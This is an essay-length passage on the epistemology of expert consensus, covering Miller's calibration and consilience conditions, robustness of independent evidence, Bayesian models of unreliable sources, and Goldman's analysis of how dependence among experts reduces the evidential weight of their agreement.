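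The reply also can't excuse every inconsistency. Suppose one detective thinks the butler is guilty because he was in the house at midnight, and another thinks so because he had fled by then. At least one of them has the evidence wrong, so their agreement is partly an accident. Miller accepts this when he says that isolated people who reach the same conclusion for incoherent reasons fail the calibration condition. A difference of interpretation seems harmless only if it doesn't lead the parties to disagree about the evidence for the claim.

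### Quantum mechanics and intuitionist mathematics

Quantum mechanics is Miller's main example of a harmless difference. Physicists represent the state of a system as a vector in a Hilbert space and use it to calculate the probability of each measurement result. In the usual textbook version of the Copenhagen interpretation, measuring the system makes the state collapse to a single outcome. On the many-worlds interpretation, nothing collapses, and every outcome occurs in some branch of reality. On hidden-variables interpretations, the particles have definite properties that the vector leaves out. These accounts contradict one another, yet physicists who hold them expect the same experimental results.

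Miller therefore limits the consensus to what all the interpretations accept, which is the theory's empirical content. An outsider can trust physicists about how a laser will behave, but she can't cite their consensus as evidence for or against many worlds. (The line isn't perfectly sharp. Some physicists treat collapse as a real process and change the equations to describe it, which leads to slightly different predictions. They are better seen as proposing a rival theory.)

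The same approach works outside physics. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Lecture 21*, notes that scientists agree that an asteroid struck present-day Mexico about 65 million years ago, but do not completely agree that it killed the dinosaurs. The outsider should defer on the impact and treat the cause of the extinction as less settled. But the claims everyone accepts may not answer her question. Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues, in *Beyond counting climate consensus*, complain that defending the consensus on "minimalist claims", such as that humans cause global warming, distracts from more urgent questions, including those about policy.

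In mathematics, different interpretations can lead people to accept different proofs. Intuitionists hold that to prove that a mathematical object exists, one has to show how to construct it. One well-known proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational starts with √2 to the power of √2. If the result is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power of √2 gives 2, which is rational. Either way an example exists, but the proof doesn't show which of the two it is, so intuitionists reject it.

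Miller says that in such a case we cannot attribute a knowledge-based consensus to the group. Miller is right about the proof, but the group can still have a knowledge-based consensus on the theorem, because both camps accept another proof that uses specific numbers. The numbers √2 and log₂9 are both irrational, and √2 to the power of log₂9 is exactly 3. The consensus fails only for theorems that nobody has proved constructively.

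### Shared standards and shared errors

Calibration ensures that experts are talking about the same thing, but it does little to ensure that they are right. The physicists who explained heat as a fluid called caloric shared a view of what exists, but there is no such fluid. Miller himself cites Stephen Jay Gould's finding that the intelligence tests the US government gave to newly arrived immigrants in the 1920s presupposed knowledge of American culture. Examiners who applied such a test carefully would have agreed closely on an immigrant's score, but they would all have underestimated the intelligence of immigrants who lacked that knowledge.

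Suppose there is a 10% chance that a field's main method is unsound, and that an unsound method would lead everyone who uses it to endorse a certain claim whether or not it is true. The experts then have at least a 10% chance of agreeing on the claim if it is false. Their agreement is therefore at most ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, however many experts there are. Someone who starts at even odds shouldn't become more than about 91% confident from their agreement alone.

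Diversity is the obvious remedy, but people who differ greatly may not share standards. According to Miller's handbook review, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga argues that a sound consensus requires procedures that limit how freely people can interpret the evidence, and that too much diversity makes this harder. He would rely on more rigorous methods of assessment. Miller thinks that social diversity is itself necessary to limit interpretation.

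Evidence-based medicine supports Miller's view here. Its supporters rank randomised trials above observational studies, and pooled analyses of trials above single trials. Yet people who apply this ranking in different ways can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. So a rigorous method still requires judgement, and a varied group is more likely to notice a shared bias. The example also shows that experts can endorse the same standard but apply it differently.

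Miller's minimal version of calibration avoids part of the conflict. It requires the parties only to accept common assumptions for the purpose of working together, so they can differ in background, values and philosophical outlook, and some can privately doubt the framework they use. Fuller's stricter version would exclude some of the people most likely to find the framework's faults.

But the minimal version still requires shared evidential standards, and these are the most likely to spread an error through a whole field. Scientists learn them in training, and Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, points out that researchers in a field tend to choose their tests in the same ways because they have had the same advisers, funders and reviewers. Even a group that is diverse in nationality and politics can have learned its standards from the same textbook.

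I think Miller asks for slightly too much here. The parties have to mean the same thing by the claim, or there is no single claim for an outsider to believe. It is less clear that they have to judge it by the same standards. Miller mentions the sociologist Harry Collins's finding that American and Italian physicists searching for gravitational waves interpreted data differently because they had different "evidential cultures". Suppose one group demanded much stronger evidence than the other before announcing a detection, and both eventually announced the same one. Their different standards would hardly be a reason to discount the agreement, and might even be a reason to trust it more, because the other group may not share a mistake in one group's standards. The outsider still needs some reason to think each group's standards are sound, since two bad methods can also give the same answer.

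### Checking for calibration from outside

An outsider can check for calibration without judging the evidence herself, most usefully by asking what would change the experts' minds. If those who agree on a claim name the same observations as decisive, they probably understand it the same way and judge it by similar standards. On climate sensitivity, for instance, Sherwood and colleagues treat the amount of cooling during the last ice age as strong evidence against values above 4.5°C. A scientist who suspects a higher value should be able to say why that evidence doesn't rule it out. If she considers the evidence irrelevant, she may have a different quantity in mind.

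It also helps to ask the experts to restate the claim in their own words, or to check whether a differently worded survey gets the same answer. This matters most for short joint statements, such as those that AI researchers have signed, because a single sentence can cover many views. For any reported consensus, *Constructing and deconstructing consensus* suggests also asking who counts as a member of the field, how anyone knows what each member thinks, and which version of the claim they all accept. Spencer's diagram looked less impressive once colleagues raised these points, because it combined two research areas and the scientists it showed as early converts worked mostly in one of them.

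None of these checks will reveal an error that all the experts share. To detect one, an outsider has to look at how the field's methods have performed on questions that were later answered by other means. For example, forecasters can compare their past predictions with what happened, and doctors can compare the results of a diagnostic test with what surgeons later find. Where no such record exists, close agreement on standards may show only that the experts had similar training.

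## Independent lines of evidence behind an agreement

A mistake built into one method misleads everyone who uses it, but a method that works differently is unlikely to contain the same mistake. This is why Miller's second condition, apparent consilience, requires varied lines of evidence behind the agreed claim.

### From Whewell to Avogadro's number

The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell used the term "consilience of inductions" for cases where inferences from different kinds of facts lead independently to the same hypothesis. Hawks gives the example of Darwin, who supported his theory with evidence from animal breeding, geology and the geography of species. Philosophers now usually call the idea robustness. Stegenga traces this word to the statistician George Box, who in 1953 called an analysis robust if its conclusions survive changes in its assumptions.

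The standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for the existence of atoms. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* recounts how Perrin argued in 1913 from the agreement of thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number. This is the number of molecules in a mole, a fixed amount of any substance (about 18 grams of water). The methods used Brownian motion (the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid), electrochemistry and the radiation from hot bodies, among other things. A fault in watching particles through a microscope would not affect a measurement of radiation, and if both measurements were faulty, they would probably give different wrong numbers. Stegenga and Menon's *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (2017) quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who thought such agreement would be miraculous if matter did not consist of molecules.

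The philosopher William Wimsatt put this reasoning into a formula. If n methods each have a probability p of giving a wrong result, and they fail independently, the probability that they are all wrong is p to the power of n. For three methods that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, that probability is only 0.8%. But if all three depend on a single step that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 20%.

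### Two results from one instrument or from two

Two positive results from different instruments are not always better evidence than two from the same one. Bovens and Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, using a model that they also used in a 2003 book.

An instrument in their model has a probability r of being reliable. In the simplest version, a reliable instrument gives a positive result exactly when the hypothesis is true. An unreliable one gives a positive result with probability a, whether or not the hypothesis is true, as if it were tossing a weighted coin. The likelihood ratios for two positive results are then:

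- from one instrument used twice: [r + (1 − r)a²] / [(1 − r)a²]
- from two instruments used once each: [r + (1 − r)a]² / [(1 − r)a]²

Let r and a both be 0.5. With one instrument, two positive results have a probability of 0.625 if the hypothesis is true and 0.125 if it is false, a ratio of five. With two instruments, the probabilities are 0.5625 and 0.0625, a ratio of nine. An outsider who starts at even odds should be 83% confident with one instrument and 90% with two.

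Suppose instead that r and a are both 0.2. Two positive results from one instrument then raise her confidence in the hypothesis to 88%, but two from different instruments raise it only to 84%. An unreliable instrument that seldom gives positive results is unlikely to give two in a row, so the second result is evidence that the instrument is reliable, and the probability that it is rises from 20% to 76%. When the results come from two instruments, the probability for each rises only to 46%.

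Two instruments are better whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is less than one half. This is always true if an instrument is at least as likely to be reliable as not, so Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions concern instruments that people had reason to distrust from the start.

### Biased sources

Claveau (2013) objects in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that few unreliable sources in science give random results the way a coin toss does. An economist might want to know whether France has high unemployment because its unemployment benefits last a long time. She calculates the correlation between the length of benefits and the unemployment rate across several countries. The correlation may mislead her, perhaps because a third factor affects both. If she repeats the calculation on the same data, she will get the same number and learn nothing. But in Bovens and Hartmann's model,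 the second result would make her more confident in her method.

Claveau therefore treats an unreliable source as biased in one direction, so that it keeps giving the same answer. A second positive result from the same source then adds no support. In the example where r and a are both 0.2, the outsider is 69% confident after one positive result. A second from the same source leaves her confidence unchanged, while a second from a different source raises it to 84%. Under this assumption, two fully independent sources always give more support than one source used twice. When sources are only partly independent, a little more independence can still weaken the support, but only if each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

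In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found exceptions to the preference for varied evidence, even when sources are probably reliable. They separate variety in the sources from variety in the predictions that the sources test, and the exceptions come from the second kind. Suppose a source is 80% likely to be reliable and otherwise has an even chance of being biased towards yes or no. It tests two predictions, each with a 30% chance of coming true if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. On Claveau and Grenier's formulas, two positive reports about one prediction take an outsider from even odds to 65%, but one positive report about each takes her only to 61%. Neither prediction was likely to come true even if the hypothesis was right, so reports that both did make her more inclined to suspect that the source is biased towards yes. Claveau and Grenier conclude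 that the preference for varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb.

These models also assume that a reliable source is never wrong. Osimani and Landes drop that assumption in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), where reliable instruments make random errors and biased ones don't always give the same result. A long run of identical results can then suggest that an instrument is biased. Suppose a reliable instrument is right 90% of the time, a biased one gives positive results 99% of the time regardless of the truth, and the instrument in use is 80% likely to be reliable. An outsider who starts out 50% confident in a hypothesis should be 81% confident after two positive results from that instrument. If all of the first ten results are positive, she should be only 72% confident, because a reliable instrument would probably have made a mistake by then.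 One positive result from each of two such instruments would make her 92% confident.

The exceptions rarely matter to an outsider who has some trust in the methods and worries mainly about systematic bias. For her, results from different sources are nearly always better evidence than repeated results from the same source. Her larger problem is finding out whether the sources are independent.

### Flaws that different methods share

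In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists thought they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. One of them, Fitz-James, observed it with both electron and light microscopes, used several techniques to preserve the bacteria, and reported using a special stain to see it in living bacteria. Others purified mesosomes and ran biochemical tests on them. Most scientists later concluded that mesosomes were artefacts. Stegenga and Menon explain that the apparently different methods shared a technique for preparing the samples.

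A claim can be true even when the lines of evidence for it share a weakness. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that can transform one type of bacteria into another, including the substance's chemical composition, molecular weight and response to enzymes. Critics replied that all six analyses used the same purified extract, which might have contained up to 5% protein that the tests of the time couldn't detect. Avery's hypothesis is now widely accepted, but the critics were right that his evidence was less varied than it looked.

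Some shared assumptions are harmless. Two microscopes may both rely on the wave theory of light, but that theory is so well established that their shared reliance on it gives little reason to discount their agreement.

Methods can fail to reinforce each other even when they share no equipment or doubtful theory. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder in La Jolla, California, where half the suspects live. The murderer left a blond hair and type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond, compared with 40% of the others, and the same percentages have type A blood. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

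To rule out such cases, Stegenga and Menon require conditional probabilistic independence. Each result must support the hypothesis, and learning one result must not change the probability of the other, whether we assume that the hypothesis is true or that it is false. The likelihood ratios then multiply. In the murder case, each clue has a ratio of 1.5, so two independent clues would have had a combined ratio of 2.25 and raised the probability to 69%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common in science.

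Agreement among theoretical models poses a more common difficulty. According to Schupbach, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd based her argument that greenhouse gases cause global warming partly on the agreement of 14 climate models, all of which include the gases as a key cause. Models of the same system usually share many simplifications, and *The epistemic value of independent lies* argues that one leading defence of such reasoning assumes an unfeasible kind of independence. An outsider should therefore count the 14 models as far fewer than 14 lines of evidence, and give more weight to their agreement with other evidence, such as measurements of past climates.

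### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach thinks probabilistic independence is the wrong test of variety. When the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jittering in water in 1827, he first suspected that the pollen's unusual size and shape were responsible, so he tried pollen from other plants. He then tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which showed that the particles didn't have to come from living things. These experiments were far from independent because they shared a medium and a way of suspending the particles, so finding a fault in one would have cast doubt on the rest. Scientists still rightly valued the series because each new material ruled out a particular explanation of the motion.

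Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* proposes an alternative inspired by Paul Horwich, who held that evidence is varied to the extent that it counts against rival hypotheses. This suits Miller's argument well, since he also infers knowledge by eliminating other explanations. It also gives an outsider something definite to ask about. In the mesosome case, the serious rival hypothesis was that the preparation had created the structure, and adding another microscope could not help rule that out.

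### Support for a claim and support for its premises

Evidence from several fields can fit together without being consilient. For example, chemists might show that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, physiologists that blocking the enzyme lowers blood pressure, and epidemiologists that lower blood pressure prevents strokes. Together, these findings form an argument that the drug prevents strokes. But each field supports a different premise, and the argument fails if any premise is false. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

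The evidence would be consilient if a randomised trial, a study of patient records and an experiment on animals each tested whether a drug prevents strokes. If each had a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of all three being wrong would be 0.8%. Wimsatt compared an argument in which each step depends on the one before to a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link, and independent lines of evidence to a web, which is at least as strong as its strongest strand.

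Evidence for separate premises is still valuable because it completes an argument. The whole argument about enzymes and blood pressure can also be one line of evidence alongside the trial. But an outsider who only counts fields will count three in both cases. To tell them apart, she has to ask which claim each field tested, and what support for the drug would remain if one field were wrong.

### Why Miller asks only for apparent consilience

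Knowing that the evidence actually converges would be better still, but Miller thinks this is too much to require because scientists have no agreed way to check. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas's review of methods for combining evidence, which include consulting experts systematically, pooling studies statistically and looking for the best overall explanation. Different methods, or different applications of the same method, can give different answers for the same evidence.

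Choosing whichever method most scientists prefer would mean using one consensus to justify another. The choice needs independent reasons, and Miller finds that no existing method is best in every respect. All of them also require judgement. People who use Bayes' rule can start from different probabilities, and people who look for the best explanation can disagree about how much simplicity matters. Miller adds that such judgements depend partly on a person's social and disciplinary background, which is one of his reasons for requiring social diversity as well.

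Miller therefore requires only that the existing evidence seem to support the claim and that the experts not ignore, overlook or suppress evidence that seems to contradict it. His reasons for not demanding proof of convergence are sound, but they also raise a problem for this weaker requirement. If competent people can disagree about whether the evidence converges, they can also disagree about whether it seems to, and he doesn't specify whose impression counts. Competent critics' impressions should presumably count, since otherwise the experts could meet the condition just by being confident.

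A consensus can meet this condition even when a contrary result exists. In 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, which contradicted what physicists believed. The team called for independent measurements, and others suggested that its clocks were not synchronized. A second experiment, ICARUS, measured neutrinos from the same beam with a different detector. OPERA's researchers eventually found faults in their measurements. Because physicists publicly examined and explained the contrary result, the episode gave outsiders no reason to trust them less.

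A set of studies with no failures can be more worrying than one with a few. If 20 independent studies each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all 20 will detect it only about 1% of the time. An outsider who finds 20 successes and no failures should suspect that some failures went unpublished. Apparent agreement between different lines of evidence is therefore more convincing when the literature includes some results that don't fit and the experts have explained them.

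### What an outsider can check

A good review article will tell an outsider which kinds of evidence support a claim, but she will find it much harder to learn whether those kinds of evidence share a weakness. Stegenga and Menon doubt that even experimenters can usually tell whether their results meet the conditions for independence. In the 1970s, biologists were still trying to work out the function of the mesosome, a supposed bacterial structure now generally regarded as an artifact of preparing cells for electron microscopy.

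Critics can make the task easier. Avery's opponents identified the step that his six analyses shared, in terms a layperson could have followed. An outsider can look for this kind of criticism and then ask whether anyone has repeated the work without the suspect step. She will usually have to trust an expert for the answer, but the question is narrower than whether the claim is true.

Suppressed or neglected evidence is harder to find. In the decades when doctors blamed peptic ulcers on excess acid, standard physiology seemed to show that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and Palmer's influential 1954 paper seemed to refute the bacterial theory. An outsider would have seen two kinds of evidence against the theory. To learn that other evidence was missing, she would have had to seek out the theory's few defenders, who had much lower standing than Palmer.

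In practice, a layperson will often have to judge the variety of the evidence by the variety of the fields that accept the claim. Toxicologists and epidemiologists publish in different journals and use different methods, so if both conclude that a chemical causes cancer, they have probably relied on different evidence. Miller found this stand-in inadequate in Tucker's account, but it may be the best one available to many laypeople.

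Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, proposed in 2025 that policymakers replace the phrase "scientific consensus" with "convergence of evidence". Hawks doubts that this would help, because scientists usually look for convergence within one discipline, while consilience requires looking beyond it. The new phrase would also be harder for outsiders to apply, since they can find out who agrees more easily than they can tell whether the evidence converges.

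### Oreskes's five hallmarks

In 2007, Naomi Oreskes used five hallmarks to argue that climate scientists were not all agreeing on a mistake. Only one of them is consilience, the convergence of different types of evidence, but human-caused warming does well on the others too. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the planet, long before anyone had measured such warming. The theory has also survived tests it could have failed. For example, if a brighter sun had caused the warming, the stratosphere would have warmed along with the lower atmosphere, but it has cooled.

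Miller objects that the consensus adds nothing to this argument. The same objection seems to apply to apparent consilience, which supports a claim whether or not anyone has agreed on it. Miller can reply that he uses the evidence to explain the agreement. The more varied the evidence seems, the less likely it is that scientists would have agreed on a falsehood.

Oreskes's hallmarks can likewise help someone who knows the evidence only in outline. Suppose a brief look at them raises an outsider's odds that the theory is true from even to three to one. She then learns that the scientists who have studied the details agree, and she judges this agreement five times as likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Her odds rise to fifteen to one, or a probability of about 94%. If she had studied the details as thoroughly as they had, their agreement would have added little. So Miller's objection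 succeeds if the hallmarks are the whole case for the theory, but not if they help an outsider decide how far to trust the scientists. Her ratio of five depends on many of those scientists having judged the details for themselves, and it should be much lower if most of them took the word of a few colleagues.

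## How dependence among experts reduces the weight of their agreement

The classic argument for trusting large numbers of judges is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors judge independently, then a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote, and this chance approaches certainty as the jury grows. When each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a jury of three, 92% on a jury of eleven, and almost always on a jury of 101.

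The theorem assumes the same conditional independence among jurors' verdicts that Stegenga and Menon require of lines of evidence. Good jurors' verdicts may match because they all respond to whether the defendant is guilty, but they must not be linked in any other way. This condition fails when jurors are dependent, meaning that they copy one another or rely on a common source and so tend to err together.

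Experts whose errors are correlated are more often right together as well as wrong together, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose two experts are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so they are 5.4 times as likely to both endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 means that they always err together, both are right 59.5% of the time and both are wrong 19.5%, and the ratio falls to 3.1. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2009), in *Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes*, found a similar pattern in juries. Stronger correlation lowers the chance of a correct verdict if the required number of votes is below a certain threshold, and raises it if the number is above. Jurors with correlated votes meet a high requirement more often,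 but the weight of their agreement also depends on how often they would meet it for a false verdict.

### Goldman's guru

In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from theirs. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better evidence than hearing it from one if all four took it uncritically from the same source.

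Goldman derives a test from Bayes' rule. Suppose expert X already believes a claim. The agreement of a second expert, Y, adds support only if

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false)

Dividing the left side by the right gives the factor by which Y's agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio. For a blind follower both sides are 1, so the factor is 1. It is also 1 if Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. A third expert has to pass the same test given what both X and Y believe, and so on.

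Y can pass Goldman's test by reaching the belief without X's help, for example by running a separate experiment. Y can also start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them. Goldman therefore requires only that Y might have noticed if X was wrong, not that Y be fully independent of X.

The test can favour a minority. If ten people repeat one source that is right 70% of the time, their combined testimony has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. The testimony of three equally reliable, independent experts on the other side has a ratio of 12.7, so an outsider should side with the three. Goldman gives the example of creationists, who he says would not deserve more trust than evolutionary scientists even if they outnumbered them. He assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do.

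The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent unless we have reason not to. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, even if they have never influenced each other. But he thinks outsiders may presume that scientists are partly independent, since scientists can be expected to criticise one another. That presumption justifies giving some weight to the number of scientists who agree, but it doesn't settle how much.

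### Do followers ever count?

David Coady holds that an opinion can add weight to another opinion even when it depends wholly on it. In *When experts disagree* (2006), he argues that Goldman's formal argument to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing.

A guru's followers could add weight to his claim if people have some skill at choosing gurus. Suppose a novice thinks a guru is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a bad one, who is right 50% of the time. If she starts out 50% confident in a claim, hearing him assert it makes her 70% confident. Suppose also that a given person would join a good guru 60% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. When she learns that this person has joined, she becomes 75% confident that the guru is good and 80% confident in his claim. More followers would raise her confidence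 in the claim further, though never above 90%.

This case passes Goldman's test. If the guru's claim is true, he is more likely to be a good guru and so more likely to have attracted the follower. So even someone who copies every opinion can add support, as long as the novice hasn't already used the guru's popularity to judge his reliability. If she has, it would be a mistake to count his followers again for each new claim.

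Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people can rely on someone's word and still think for themselves. A scientist who accepts a colleague's result may still watch for signs that the colleague is unreliable and be ready to reject the result. Lackey would count such a scientist's agreement as evidence. She thinks someone who does none of this is not really an expert on the question, so the guru's followers don't show that a dependent expert's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman could accept most of this, but a scientist's readiness to reject a false result helps an outsider only if the scientist would have had a fair chance of noticing that this particular result was false.

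Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), assesses expert agreement by what an outsider should have expected beforehand. If she could have predicted with certainty that two or twenty experts would agree with each other, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one expert's belief. This applies even when no expert copies another. For example, two people who type the same sum into identical calculators will get the same answer, so the second answer can't reveal a fault in the calculators' design.

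Barnett's principle about certain agreement is hard to dispute, but agreement that is only highly predictable can still be strong evidence. Two independent experts who are each right 99% of the time agree about 98% of the time, and the second expert's agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by 99. A follower who repeats the first expert 98% of the time, whether or not the expert is right, adds no evidence. The outsider therefore needs to know why agreement was predictable, and in particular how likely the second expert was to repeat a mistake.

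### When dependence improves judgement

Scientists catch mistakes by discussing their work, and few could complete a modern experiment alone. It would therefore make little sense to ask them to stop talking to each other so that their agreement would be stronger evidence.

Suppose one expert is right 70% of the time. A colleague reads her argument and endorses it 95% of the time if the conclusion is true, but only 30% of the time if it is false. The colleague's endorsement multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3.2. An equally reliable expert who worked alone and reached the same conclusion would multiply it by only 2.3, so a careful reader can add more evidence than an independent colleague. But if the reader endorsed false conclusions 90% of the time, the factor would be only about 1.06.

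Dependence can also make a group more trustworthy, as when experts divide their labour. If ten specialists each do part of a study and rely on one another for the rest, together they may be right 95% of the time when none of them could have done better than 70% alone. An outsider should then count the team as one opinion, but with a likelihood ratio of 19 instead of the 2.3 at most that a specialist working alone would merit. The number of people who agree is therefore a poor measure of how trustworthy they are when they depend on one another.

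### Ten experts and a possible common source

Suppose ten experts are each right 70% of the time, so that each affirms a true claim with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.3. All ten affirm a claim. If they judged independently:

- P(all affirm if true) = 0.7^10 ≈ 0.0282
- P(all affirm if false) = 0.3^10 ≈ 0.0000059
- likelihood ratio ≈ 4,800

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten are repeating one source, which is itself right 70% of the time:

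- P(all affirm if true) = 0.9 × 0.0282 + 0.1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.0954
- P(all affirm if false) = 0.9 × 0.0000059 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0300
- likelihood ratio ≈ 3.2

An outsider who starts at even odds should be 99.98% confident in the first case and only 76% confident in the second. A single expert's opinion would have made her 70% confident.

A 10% doubt about the experts' independence weakens the evidence from their agreement so much because ten independent experts would almost never all affirm a falsehood, while ten people repeating one source would do so 30% of the time. Nearly all the risk of a unanimous mistake therefore comes from the possibility of a common source. Hearing all ten agree should also raise the outsider's probability that they are repeating one source from 10% to about 80%.

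She would need to be very sure of their independence to recover much of the lost weight. If the chance of a common source is 1%, the ratio is about 12, and if it is 0.1%, about 95. Consulting more experts lowers the ratio. If a hundred experts all agree and the chance of a common source is still 10%, the ratio is 2.3, the same as for one expert, because a hundred independent people who are each wrong 30% of the time would almost never all agree. More accurate experts help more. If each expert and the possible source are right 99% of the time, and the chance of a common source is again 10%, the ratio is about 900 when ten agree, compared with 99 for one expert.

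Partial dependence among experts can make unanimous errors much more common, even if the experts don't all repeat a single source. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. The simulation links the advisers by making each one's performance depend partly on a shared factor and partly on chance. When the correlation between their performances is 0.2, all 14 are wrong about once in 2,000 questions. At 0.5, they are all wrong about once in 66.

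### Dissent as a sign that experts judge for themselves

In this example, the outsider should be more confident in the claim if one of the ten experts disagrees than if all ten agree. Experts who all repeat one source can't disagree, so a single dissenter proves that they judged independently. The likelihood ratio is about 880 for a vote of nine to one, about 160 for eight to two, and 5.4 for six to four, compared with 3.2 for a unanimous vote.

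This is an extreme version of Dellsén's argument that unanimity can be a sign of groupthink. The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that either everyone copies or nobody does. Suppose instead that nine of the ten experts may be repeating one source while the tenth always thinks for herself, and that the outsider doesn't know which expert is the independent one. If there is a 10% chance of this arrangement, unanimity has a ratio of 8.3 and a nine-to-one vote has a ratio of only 6.2. The dissenter may be the independent expert, in which case her dissent is little evidence of how the others formed their opinions.

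Dissent is better evidence that a field's members think for themselves when the dissenters had the same teachers as the majority and depend on the majority for jobs and funding. Pressure to conform would have silenced these people first, so their dissent is much stronger evidence than that of a lone contrarian with no ties to the field.

Dellsén has also argued that open disagreement on some questions is a reason to trust scientists on the questions where they agree. Biologists who accept common descent, for example, have argued vigorously about how evolution proceeds. If they habitually deferred to a few leaders, we would expect fewer such arguments. The inference is reasonable, but scientists can tolerate disputes about details while punishing dissent on a claim that their field's funding or political standing depends on.

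### The effective number of experts

When experts give numerical estimates, there is a simple way to measure how much dependence reduces their value. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. If n experts' errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of experts is

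n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

To derive the formula, suppose that each expert's error has variance v, a measure of its typical size. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent estimates has one of v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. With r = 0.1, ten experts count as about five and a hundred count as about nine. However many experts there are, they can't count as more than ten, because the result approaches 1/r as n grows. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) attributes this limit to a constant loss of accuracy from correlation. Averaging cancels the errors peculiar to each expert but leaves the errors they share.

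*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit of 1/r for experts who state probabilities. The formula also fits the results of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which tested nine AI language models on 1,000 questions with known answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if the judges were independent.

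The formula assumes that the experts give numerical estimates, that their errors average out to zero, and that all their errors are equally variable and equally correlated. Clemen and Winkler paid special attention to normally distributed errors, which follow a bell curve, and considered this a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. Under similar assumptions, *Phantom Evidence* (2026) shows that the expected weight of the evidence, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, grows in proportion to the effective number.

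The formula can be badly misleading when experts answer a yes-or-no question unanimously. In the example with a 10% chance of a common source, the correlation between any two experts' errors is exactly 0.1, so the ten experts have an effective number of 5.3. Agreement among that many independent experts would have a likelihood ratio of about 86, but the correct ratio is 3.2. The effective number reflects the group's average performance, and these ten experts judge independently most of the time. Their unanimity makes it more likely, however, that they relied on a common source, and they may well have done so in this case.

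It is also easy to put the wrong correlation into the formula. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Putting that figure into the formula would make the 13 worth only 1.6 independent forecasters. Broomell and Budescu also report correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and conclude that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile.

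These figures are correlations between the experts' opinions, though, and good experts' opinions are correlated partly because they track the truth. Suppose the true values that forecasters try to predict have a variance of 4, and each forecaster adds an independent error with a variance of 1. Their forecasts will have a correlation of 0.8 even though their errors are uncorrelated, so every extra forecaster is worth consulting. Estimating the correlation between errors requires comparing the forecasts with what happened. This is impossible on questions that nobody has yet answered by other means, so the outsider can only guess at r from what she knows about how the experts work.

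### Experts who never copy one another

Even experts who never discuss a question can make the same mistakes, because the same things influence them. Broomell and Budescu cite earlier writers who trace the correlation between experts to common data, similar training and methods, and open discussion. They model each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence, plus some random error. Suppose two experts see the same two pieces of evidence, which have a correlation of 0.5, and make no random errors. If one gives the first piece twice the weight of the second and the other does the reverse, their conclusions still have a correlation of 0.93. Experts can disagree about how to weigh the evidence and still reach nearly the same conclusions.

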